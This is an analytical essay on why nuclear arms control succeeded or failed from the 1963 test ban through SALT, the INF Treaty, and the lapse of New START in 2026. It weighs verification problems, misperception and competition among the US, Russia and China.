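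### Earthquakes, explosions and spies

A nuclear test ban seemed easier to check than a ban on bombs, because other countries can detect a test from far away. Explosions in the air scatter radioactive debris that those countries can collect, and underwater explosions send sound over great distances. An underground test can trap its debris, leaving mainly the shaking of the ground as evidence.

Seismometers abroad can record that shaking, but earthquakes shake the ground too. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. Background noise may hide this difference when the signal is weak.

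The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious shock. Soviet negotiators accepted that extra information might be needed, but wanted each visit to be voluntary. They regarded compulsory inspections as "espionage". But if visits were voluntary, a government could refuse any that would expose a violation.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the Soviet position to the danger of revealing military secrets. They cite a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to which Moscow mainly feared that access to its territory would give the Americans more targets. Soviet leaders also objected on political grounds to any authority on their soil that they did not control. The paper is evidence of what American analysts thought, and few internal Soviet records are available to check it. But in a public proposal in 1959, the Soviet Union said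 that information from inspections might be used against a country's security before disarmament was complete.

The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty that same year. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that it did not oppose inspections on principle, and it does suggest that Moscow cared where the inspectors went. But inspectors at the remote Soviet research stations there would find no missile bases and could hardly weaken the government's authority at home, so we cannot tell from the treaty which of these concerns mattered more.

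### How many inspections would have been enough?

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to some inspections and were arguing about how many to allow each year. The United States lowered its demands as the talks went on, but still wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept.

The right number of inspections depends on how well the seismometers work. Suppose that five secret tests are hidden among the year's suspicious shocks, and that inspectors choose shocks at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site. The table gives their chance of catching at least one test.

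| Suspicious shocks, including five tests | 3 inspections | 10 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 42% |
| 20 | 60% | 98% |

In this example, instruments that rule out 80 earthquakes help more than seven extra inspections. The instruments also expose no military secrets, so better seismology could have narrowed the dispute without either side trusting the other more. Real inspectors would probably choose better than at random, but they might fail to find the exact spot.

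The two governments then misunderstood each other about the number. Soviet leaders believed American officials had hinted that they would accept a very small yearly quota, and offered one. The Americans replied that they had never agreed to so few. This misperception concerned the other side's terms rather than its aims, but it could still do damage. A leader who has persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept a concession looks foolish when the other side rejects it, and will struggle to persuade them to make another.

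Clearing up the misunderstanding would not have been enough to produce a treaty, because the two sides would still have wanted different numbers of inspections. The transparency-security trade-off explains why Moscow would not let inspectors go wherever they liked, but it explains the later dispute over numbers less well. A few extra visits a year, with rules about routes and equipment, would have revealed little more than the first few. Haggling and domestic politics probably mattered more by then. An American president needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so he had to satisfy senators who feared Soviet cheating more than he did.

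### Why the 1963 treaty stopped at the ground

In 1963 the governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty without solving the inspection problem. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Each side could rely on national technical means, its own instruments outside the other's territory, to detect the banned tests. The Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors, and it did not accept compulsory inspections on its territory until the second half of the 1980s.

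Washington and Moscow signed where they could detect cheating from outside and failed to agree where they could not. They made both choices at the same time, with the same beliefs about each other, which suggests that easier detection of underground tests could have made a full ban possible. Knowing each other's true aims might also have been enough. If Washington had known that Moscow meant to comply with a full ban, it would have needed few inspections, and if Moscow had known that inspectors would not be used to find targets, it could have allowed more of them.

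But the treaty may have left out underground tests for reasons other than verification. Radioactive fallout made atmospheric tests easy to detect, and it also frightened the public, so governments had more reason to give up those tests than underground ones. Underground testing also let both sides keep developing new warheads. Some officials in each country wanted to do so whether or not a ban could be verified, and disagreement about inspections gave them a respectable reason to leave underground tests out.

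## Why did the superpowers limit some nuclear weapons and not others after 1969?

In November 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT. Over the next 18 years they agreed to limit missile defences, missile launchers and a class of shorter-range missiles. They did not agree to stop putting several warheads on one missile, and in 1986 they came close to very deep cuts but left without an agreement. The test ban of 1963 had covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Ease of detection also explains some, but not all, of the later results.

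| | Result | How could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile defences** | Treaty in 1972 | Satellites |
| **Launchers for long-range missiles** | Five-year limit in 1972. The US Senate never approved a longer treaty, signed in 1979 | Satellites |
| **Several warheads on one missile** | No ban | Tests were visible from outside, but factories and loaded missiles were not |
| **Deep cuts tied to limits on missile defence** | No agreement in 1986 | Checking was not the main dispute |
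| **Intermediate-range land-based missiles** | Ban in 1987 | Inspectors |

### Why both sides gave up most missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, shoots down incoming missiles. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and a surprise attack destroys 80. If the attacker's ABMs can stop 20 missiles, none of the remaining missiles will get through. The same ABMs would stop only a fifth of the missiles if the country fired all 100 first. Missile defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and a worried rival can overcome it by building more missiles.

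President Johnson proposed a limit on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems in the mid-1960s, partly to avoid the cost of a race, but the Soviets agreed to talk too late for him to negotiate one. President Nixon wanted to build an ABM system. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, by John D. Maurer, describes how Nixon's officials split over the issue. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American computing and electronics would produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban ABM systems because they thought any deployment would upset the nuclear balance.

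In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 sites. They began to favour a strict treaty because it would hold the Soviet Union to the few sites Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equality. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 gave each side two sites, later reduced to one.

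Domestic opposition to a weapon therefore helped produce a limit on it. Some of the treaty's American supporters wanted a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, while the Pentagon wanted a pause during which American research could move ahead. The Pentagon secured the right to keep testing some systems, research new ones, and leave the treaty if the country's "supreme interests" required it. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own options open, so cheating was not their main concern.

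### Counting launchers from space

In a separate 1972 agreement, the two governments froze their numbers of missile silos and submarine launch tubes for five years. Bowdoin College's *Echoes of the Steppe* notes that the agreement left out bombers and warheads. The Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* puts the limits on land-based long-range missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the smaller number because it had more warheads and more accurate missiles.

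Coe and Vaynman credit the SALT agreement to better satellites. They compare it with the American freeze proposal of 1964, which covered the missiles themselves and so called for inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately disliked inspections too, because inspectors might learn about American warheads. Satellites could not count missiles reliably, but they could count silos and submarines, so the SALT negotiators limited those instead and dropped the inspections.

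The comparison between 1964 and SALT is weaker than it looks. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix dates the SALT agreement to 1979 and says the main change since 1964 was the launch of American spy satellites. But the governments signed it in 1972, and American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites before 1964. Better satellites may still have helped, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, the number of Soviet land-based long-range missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, while the American number had not grown since 1967. A freeze in 1972 left Moscow with more launchers than Washington, which the 1964 proposal would not have done.

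The United States also gave up little in the freeze. American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), explain that Washington did not intend to build more land-based missiles and that its next submarine missiles were not due until the 1980s. In return, the freeze stopped a Soviet build-up of about 200 land-based missiles a year. The agreement did not limit the one active American programme, which was to put several warheads on each missile.

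### The failure to ban multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all its missiles to destroy 50 silos. With three per missile, it could destroy all 100 silos using 67 missiles and have 33 left. Limiting each side to 100 launchers would not remove this incentive to strike first.

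Both governments offered to restrict MIRVs in 1970, but on different terms.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Ban | No ban |
| **Production** | No ban | Ban |
| **Deployment** | Ban | Ban |
| **Inspectors** | Required | Refused |

The United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. The American offer to ban tests would have kept the Soviets from catching up while letting the United States stockpile MIRVs, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet offer would have let Moscow run its own tests but banned production. Washington could not have checked that ban, because satellites cannot see inside a factory and Moscow would not admit inspectors.

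The Americans argued that multiple warheads strengthened deterrence. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973) quotes Soviet delegate Vladimir Semenov's reply in April 1970. He said the Americans were considering only missiles in silos, although both sides also had submarines. He added that early warning might let a country launch its missiles before the attack arrived, leaving the enemy to hit empty silos. This can hardly have reassured the Americans, since a country that launches on warning could start a war over a false alarm.

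An obvious compromise was to ban testing, production and deployment together. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, a member of the American delegation recalled asking Washington for permission to add a production ban to the American offer, but Washington refused. He said senior Soviet officials later told him they thought Moscow would have accepted a test ban, even though only the Americans had tested. Kissinger believed the Soviets were not ready for a ban, but the delegate thought Kissinger was not sure enough of this to let the delegation find out.

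The delegate had wanted a ban, and his Soviet contacts were only guessing what their leaders would have done. But there are other reasons to doubt that the White House wanted a deal. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment. They may have let the American offer go forward because they expected Moscow to refuse the inspectors.

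There was also little time to agree on a MIRV test ban. A ban was easiest to verify before either side had finished testing. Once MIRVs were in service, satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Time's contemporary report *SALT* described the American MIRV as practically operational and predicted that the Soviets would delay serious talks until they had caught up. The Pentagon wanted to press ahead with MIRVs, while Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted a test ban first.

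The American lead did not last. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so Soviet MIRVs eventually threatened American silos. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, calls Nixon and Kissinger's decision a "MIRV mistake". When the next round of talks began, the Soviets had less reason to want a ban. In *The Soviet SALT Position*, a memorandum to Kissinger, the White House official Hyland noted that a broad Soviet proposal did not mention MIRVs by name.

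### SALT II and the Senate

The two governments signed a longer treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It would have capped, but not banned, missiles with several warheads. American opponents thought it left the Soviet Union with too large an advantage in heavy missiles and doubted the United States could detect cheating. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. The Senate never approved the treaty, although both governments largely kept to its limits for several years.

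Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics hinders arms control mainly because of the transparency-security trade-off. If inspections had been safe, the two governments could have adopted whatever monitoring the most suspicious senators demanded. That would have reassured senators who feared cheating, but not those who disliked the terms or opposed signing anything with Moscow after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

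### Arms control as a way to compete

Another explanation is that governments used the talks to compete. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a SALT agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best." *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats such calculations as one of several motives behind the ABM Treaty. The historian James Cameron, as Coe and Vaynman summarise him, argues that beliefs about the value of nuclear superiority affected how willing the United States was to negotiate. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that American leaders thought technology could still shift the nuclear balance, and used arms control to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

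Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. If an arms race would leave the United States ahead, both sides could save money by signing a treaty that left it just as far ahead.

But the rivals would have to agree on who would win the race. Suppose they are competing for influence worth 100, and a race would cost each side 5. If each expects to end up with 60, each will demand at least 55 in a treaty, and no treaty can give them 110 in total. Better inspections would not help, because the two sides disagree about the future. The MIRV talks may have failed partly because the Pentagon expected American technology to stay ahead, while Moscow expected to catch up.

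### Reykjavik

In October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles, and at times all nuclear weapons, at a summit in Reykjavik. Gorbachev would agree only if work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme for a partly space-based missile defence, was confined to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

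The dispute over how to interpret the ABM Treaty came partly from the compromise of 1972. The treaty banned tests of new kinds of missile defence but allowed research, and officials in the Reagan administration wanted to read its limits loosely.

Deep cuts also made missile defence more dangerous. Suppose again that a surprise attack destroys 80 per cent of a country's missiles and the attacker can intercept 20 of those fired back. A country that starts with 1,000 missiles will get 180 through, but one that starts with 100 will get none through. Gorbachev therefore had good reason to insist on limiting defences before he gave up most of his missiles. Reagan also had a reason to want defences. If the Soviet Union secretly kept 10 missiles after both sides had promised to destroy them all, 20 good interceptors could stop them.

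Reagan and Gorbachev would probably not have reached a deal even if each had better understood the other's aims. Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology, and he may have meant it, but he could not bind later presidents to his offer. Better monitoring would have reduced Reagan's need for a missile defence as insurance against cheating, but Gorbachev would still have feared that the United States would openly build one after the cuts.

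Both leaders may also have misjudged the technology. The United States was still nowhere near a working missile shield when the Cold War ended. If they had known in 1986 how far off it was, Gorbachev would have had less to fear from the tests and Reagan less to lose by postponing them. In 1914, governments similarly misjudged both each other and how effective an attack would be.

### How inspectors checked one missile without seeing another

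In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for one on missile defence. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II could reach the Soviet Union within minutes. Both used mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss, so verifying a ban required inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman describe how both sides worried about what inspections might reveal. Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any missile-related site. Moscow refused, and American officials came to realise that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, where they might see stealth technology or secret industrial processes. Officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it might let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested giving up on-site inspections.

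One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the still-legal SS-25. The two missiles had matching first stages but different second stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's container, without showing inspectors the rest of the SS-25. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one factory in each country and visits, some at short notice, to other listed sites. In terms of the earlier model, inspectors had enough chance of detecting cheating without learning too much else.

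By then the Soviets sometimes asked for more access than the Americans would give. They proposed letting inspectors inside missile factories, while the United States had asked only to station them at the gates. A month before the signing, the two sides were still arguing about which American sites to exclude from inspection.

### Why did Moscow agree in 1987?

Coe and Vaynman credit a drop in the risks of openness, and the sensor is good evidence for their explanation. But talks in the early 1980s also faced obstacles other than secrecy. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe.

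Soviet leaders also became more willing to admit inspectors. In August 1986 the Politburo debated inspections of conventional forces in Europe. The head of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreigners would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame." The civilians overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the old secrecy had mostly hidden weaknesses.

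Coe and Vaynman conclude that inspections threatened the Soviet generals' reputations more than the country's safety. But if inspections reveal that an army is disorganised, an attacker can exploit that. Civilian leaders could dismiss this danger more easily if they thought an American attack was unlikely. Openness may therefore have come to seem less dangerous partly because Soviet beliefs about the United States had changed.

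Soviet economic decline gave Gorbachev a reason to want arms cuts. Scholars in the late 1980s put Soviet military spending at 15 to 17 per cent of national output, according to Coe and Vaynman. Economic decline does not explain why he chose such intrusive inspections, or why earlier leaders with a weak economy had refused them.

Gorbachev's concessions may also have worked as costly signals of the kind in Kydd's theory. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy many more missiles than the United States, and letting inspectors watch its factories would have been risky for a state that planned to cheat. But Gorbachev made these concessions as part of a negotiated deal, so it is hard to know whether they won Washington's trust or simply gave it good terms. He announced large unilateral troop cuts only in December 1988, a year after the treaty.

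### Could political upheaval have helped?

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in one country can make arms control more likely, because its rival becomes less sure of its old assumptions about that country. A rival that was confident the country would cheat may now think a closely monitored deal is worth the risk, while one that used to trust the country may want a written agreement with light monitoring as a hedge.

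A version of the earlier games shows why doubt can help. Suppose a limit that both sides keep is worth 4, an arms race is worth 2, and being cheated without noticing is worth 0. Inspections lower the payoff by 0.5 and have a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time for the other side to return to the arms race.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Arms race | Limit without inspections | Limit with inspections |
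|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

If the state sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival will comply with a limit, it should keep arming. At 40 per cent, it should accept a limit with inspections, even though it still thinks the rival will probably cheat. At 90 per cent, inspections are not worth the trouble.

Vaynman finds signs of such doubt on both sides before the 1987 treaty. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers studied the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections and Reagan's troubles after the Iran-Contra scandal, which involved secret arms sales to Iran. In September 1987 Reagan's officials met with him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, so her argument about the Soviet side rests partly on inference.

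Upheaval does not always lead to agreement. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the missile talks collapsed during that time. Vaynman claims only that uncertainty makes agreements more likely. In her account, unlike in the theory of costly signals, a state can take this risk while it still thinks its rival is probably hostile.

### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

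Jervis (2001) argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma but was rooted in a clash of social systems. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was. Soviet leaders did not plan to conquer Western Europe, but they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. In Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that no one could hold back an idea. American leaders therefore thought they could be safe only if Soviet influence shrank, and their efforts to shrink it looked much like expansion.

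Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but their fears, the technology or events beyond their control prevent them from becoming safe. Understanding each other better would not be enough to end such a conflict. He thinks the Cold War ended only after Gorbachev stopped seeing world politics as a class struggle.

He is more hopeful about the arms race itself. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate after any American attack. He argues that from then on, leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to gain from superiority, and that greater empathy could have brought them closer to a common interest. The Pentagon's request for four American ABM sites to one Soviet site does not disprove this, since it may have wanted the lead as insurance. But the Soviets would have been at a disadvantage whatever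 the Pentagon's motive.

The answers to the two test questions differ by weapon. For MIRVs, both are probably no. Knowing Soviet aims would probably not have been enough to produce a limit, because Nixon and Kissinger wanted the weapon and expected to stay ahead. Better monitoring would have removed Washington's objection to a production ban, but not its wish to keep its lead. The pursuit of advantage therefore best explains the failure, even if fear motivated that pursuit.

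Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in 1983 but produced a treaty in 1987. The new sensor made inspections safer, and without it both governments would have found a ban much harder to accept. But the Soviet leaders of 1983 would probably have refused inspectors even with the sensor. Soviet beliefs and the risk of inspections changed within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from the treaty whether either change alone would have been enough.

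## Why have the United States, Russia and China not agreed on nuclear limits?

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. China has never accepted a ceiling on its arsenal, which is growing quickly. When the leaders of all three countries met in November 2026, they promised only to talk about nuclear risks.

### How New START ended

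The expired treaty, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, capped the number of warheads these carried, and let each country inspect the other's bases. Perkovich writes in his paper *No Losers* that both sides had made the required cuts by 2018. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year later.

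President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits after it expired, to leave time to negotiate a new one. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump rejected the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as the two main obstacles to an extension.

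The difficulty of monitoring explains little of the failure to agree. The United States and Russia had already agreed on inspections, and Russia withdrew from them during the war in Ukraine. Without inspectors, each side could still have counted the other's silos and bombers by satellite, though not the warheads on each missile. Washington had a different reason to refuse Putin's offer. The limits would have restricted its response to China, which the treaty did not cover.

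### How large are the three arsenals?

The Polish analysis *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, from Portal Obronny, uses estimates from the Council on Foreign Relations. The table also shows what each state would face if the other two acted together.

| | Warheads in stockpile | The other two combined |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 3,700 | 5,000 |
| **Russia** | 4,400 | 4,300 |
| **China** | 600 | 8,100 |

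Other counts put the American and Russian totals above 5,000 each, probably because they include retired warheads.

China had roughly 200 warheads for decades. The Pentagon estimated that it had just over 200 in 2020 and 500 in 2023, and projected 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035 (Zhao, *Chinese Nuclear Policy*, 2024).

Chinese officials argue that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut their much larger arsenals first. In a 2025 white paper, China proposed instead that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that critics call such a promise unenforceable.

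China can fairly object that a freeze today would leave it with about a sixth of the American stockpile. But the United States could hardly make the first cut alone. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. That cut would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads against Russia's 4,400, so it would want Russia to cut about 2,700 at the same time.

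### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. In their joint statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

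They promised no cuts, ceilings or inspections and set no timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the goals were not ambitious, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The five countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without producing any limits.

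There were small signs of movement. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. He may have been softening the condition, or just avoiding an argument at a summit he was hosting.

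The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that it would be significant if the leaders committed to expert talks and gave clear orders to begin them. The leaders made the commitment but announced no such orders. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov later said that diplomats would continue the work but that no three-way consultations were planned yet, according to the Russian news report *Ушаков* (Life.ru).

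The leaders said they were committed to "strategic stability", but they may not have meant the same thing by it. American experts usually take the term to mean that neither side is tempted to strike first or race for more weapons. Zhao (2024) explains in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese leaders mean the stability of the whole relationship, including American acceptance of China's political system. An American could therefore expect talks about missiles while a Chinese counterpart expected talks about Taiwan.

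### Why three ceilings are harder than two

Two rivals can each accept equality. With three, a state may worry that the other two will act together, and want to match both. Let *U*, *R* and *C* be the ceilings for the United States, Russia and China. If all three want to match the other two combined, the ceilings must satisfy

*U* ≥ *R* + *C*, *R* ≥ *U* + *C* and *C* ≥ *U* + *R*.

Adding the first two inequalities gives *U* + *R* ≥ *U* + *R* + 2*C*, which is possible only if *C* is zero. Adding the other pairs gives zero for *R* and *U* too, so the only ceilings that satisfy all three countries are zero.

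Less extreme demands also fail. Suppose the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, while Russia wants only to equal the United States. Then *R* ≥ *U* ≥ *R* + *C*, which again is possible only if China has no warheads. Without a treaty, these demands would produce an endless arms race. With China fixed at 600 warheads, the United States would build up to 5,000 to match today's combined total, Russia would follow to 5,000, and the United States would then go to 5,600.

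However, the proof depends on what the states want, and a state that only needs to be able to retaliate doesn't have to match its rivals' arsenals. Suppose each of the three has 400 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. One attacker could destroy 200 of a rival's missiles, but two attacking together could destroy all 400. If each state instead kept half its missiles on submarines that nobody could find, 200 would survive even a joint attack, so equal ceilings of 400 would be safe for all three.

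According to Perkovich, the United States feels that it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and defeat both if deterrence fails. It therefore wants a stronger combination of offensive and defensive forces than either country has. He finds that supporters of an American build-up have no plausible plan for stopping Russia and China from building up in response.

How large a nuclear force the United States needs also depends on how likely Russia and China are to fight together. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) cites their joint exercises and landings by each country's bombers on the other's territory. These show that the two armed forces cooperate, but not that either government would risk nuclear war for the other. An American planner could reasonably prepare for a joint attack while thinking it unlikely, and Russia and China could reasonably see those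 preparations as a threat.

More countries would complicate the talks further. Russia wants British and French weapons to count toward any limits. China also has to consider India, which has to consider Pakistan. Perkovich notes that a negotiation covering the South Asian rivalries would need at least five participants.

Some three-way limits might still be possible. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that all three countries could voluntarily keep to New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below it even if it loaded every launcher it has. The Pentagon counts about 400 Chinese intercontinental missiles (Ellis, 2025, *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*). But the United States would have to accept that Russia and China could together deploy 1,400. The proposal also lacks a formal verification system and could become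 unstable without one.

### Does China need secrecy?

China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so enough of them must survive an attack for it to retaliate. Portal Obronny argues that a force of this size relies on concealment, and that openness would help an enemy find its targets. On this view, Beijing resists inspections because of its strategy, and a better offer would not change that. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse Open Skies in 1955.

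The argument is stronger for mobile missiles and submarines than for silos, because inspecting a silo reveals much less once a rival knows where it is. Foreign researchers found China's new silo fields, though Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills.

Secrecy also can't explain why China avoids some very modest agreements. Russia has agreements with both the United States and China to exchange advance notice of certain missile launches. China and the United States have no such agreement, although Beijing voluntarily notified Washington of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. Advance notice of a test doesn't reveal where other missiles are, and China's willingness to sign with Russia suggests that its objection stems from its relationship with Washington.

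Zhao reports that Chinese officials want the United States to stabilise political relations before discussing nuclear issues. The two governments held arms-control talks in November 2023, but China broke them off over American arms sales to Taiwan. If Beijing thinks Washington wants the talks more than China does, it can use them to seek concessions elsewhere, much as it could with the hotline in Weisiger's example.

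### What do Beijing and Moscow fear?

In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) studied Chinese strategists' debates about nuclear policy in Chinese-language sources. The strategists increasingly feared that the United States would use a few smaller nuclear weapons in a war, or threaten China's nuclear forces with non-nuclear weapons. The researchers found limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy, but concluded that it was changing its forces to make sure it could retaliate.

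This is evidence of a security dilemma, but not necessarily of misperception, because American conventional weapons may well be able to threaten Chinese missiles, whatever Washington intends. But the study suggests Americans would be wrong to treat the build-up alone as proof of a new, aggressive nuclear strategy.

Zhao thinks military fears only partly explain China's nuclear build-up. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan launched his missile-defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. American forces have since improved gradually, while China has built three large silo fields at once. Missiles that can manoeuvre around missile defences would also be a better answer to them than silos. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up, and some still told Zhao privately that they did not understand its military purpose.

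His own explanation is that Xi wants a larger arsenal mainly for its political effect. Xi expected American hostility to grow as China became stronger, and believed that visible nuclear strength would make Washington accept China's rise. He began calling for a "powerful" missile force in December 2012. China's repression at home and its military bases in the South China Sea then alarmed Western governments, and their reaction seemed to confirm the hostility he expected. By 2021 he was telling the armed forces to speed up the buildup.

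Zhao calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Xi may have made the mistake Jervis described, of blaming a rival's character for behaviour that was partly a response to Xi's own actions. Zhao also finds that Beijing considers its own build-up stabilising and blames the United States for all the instability. He sees both insecurity and ambition in Xi's policy, a combination that Glaser thought the spiral and deterrence models missed. Much of Zhao's evidence comes from speeches and military writings, so his account of Xi's private reasoning is partly inference.

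Better information might therefore help less than once seemed likely. In *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, Zhao (2020) hoped that clearing up some misperceptions about missile defence could help prevent an arms race. Four years later, he thought such technical worries were probably not the main cause. Trump has since announced a much larger defence, the Golden Dome, which gives China better reason to worry.

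The evidence on Russia is thinner. Perkovich quotes Putin's claim in February 2023 that the West had "one goal", to break up Russia. Putin may have believed it, but he was also justifying a war to his own people. Russia had better reason to doubt American promises because the United States had left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying with it. The United States had reason to doubt Russia too, because Russia had deployed a missile that the 1987 INF Treaty banned. Both sides could therefore doubt that a new treaty would last without misreading each other.

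### Must arms control fail?

Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks better understanding would only make the conflict clearer. On his account, the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia are arming to replace it, so a limit that keeps the balance stable would defeat their purpose. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. He does not object to conversation, but he opposes turning it into negotiation.

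His evidence includes Putin's talk of an "irreconcilable" struggle, Russian cheating and the speed of China's build-up. All of this is consistent with greed, but frightened states may also arm, cheat and talk of struggle. His claim that Moscow has no interest in mutual restraint is also hard to reconcile with Putin's offer to keep the New START limits. The offer may have been an easy way to hold back American forces, but even an ambitious state can prefer a limit to an arms race it might lose.

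Another problem for Trachtenberg's argument is that the superpowers signed the Cold War treaties while their aims still conflicted. He replies that the Soviet Union used the ABM Treaty to its own advantage and then built up its offensive missiles. That may show that the treaty was a bad bargain, but it doesn't rule out a bargain that would have served both sides.

American politics may also make agreement harder. Perkovich argues that polarisation makes it unlikely that most elected officials would support any deal Russia or China would accept. He adds that recent administrations have invited China to negotiate on terms they knew it would refuse, which helped them win money for new weapons. If he is right about this, China's refusals are weak evidence that it would reject every limit.

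### What evidence would settle it?

The size of China's arsenal won't show whether China is building weapons only to be able to retaliate. Suppose it wants 50 warheads to reach their targets after a surprise attack that destroys 80 per cent of its force. If American defences can stop 100 warheads, China needs 750 before the attack. If they can stop 250, it needs 1,500, the number the Pentagon projects for 2035.

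We would learn more from China's response to a serious offer. Perkovich suggests trading limits on American interceptors for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. If China accepted and slowed its building, Trachtenberg's view would be hard to maintain. If it refused terms that protected its ability to retaliate, fear of a disarming attack would seem a less important motive. Zhao's account suggests that Xi might instead take the offer as proof that the build-up was working, and continue it.

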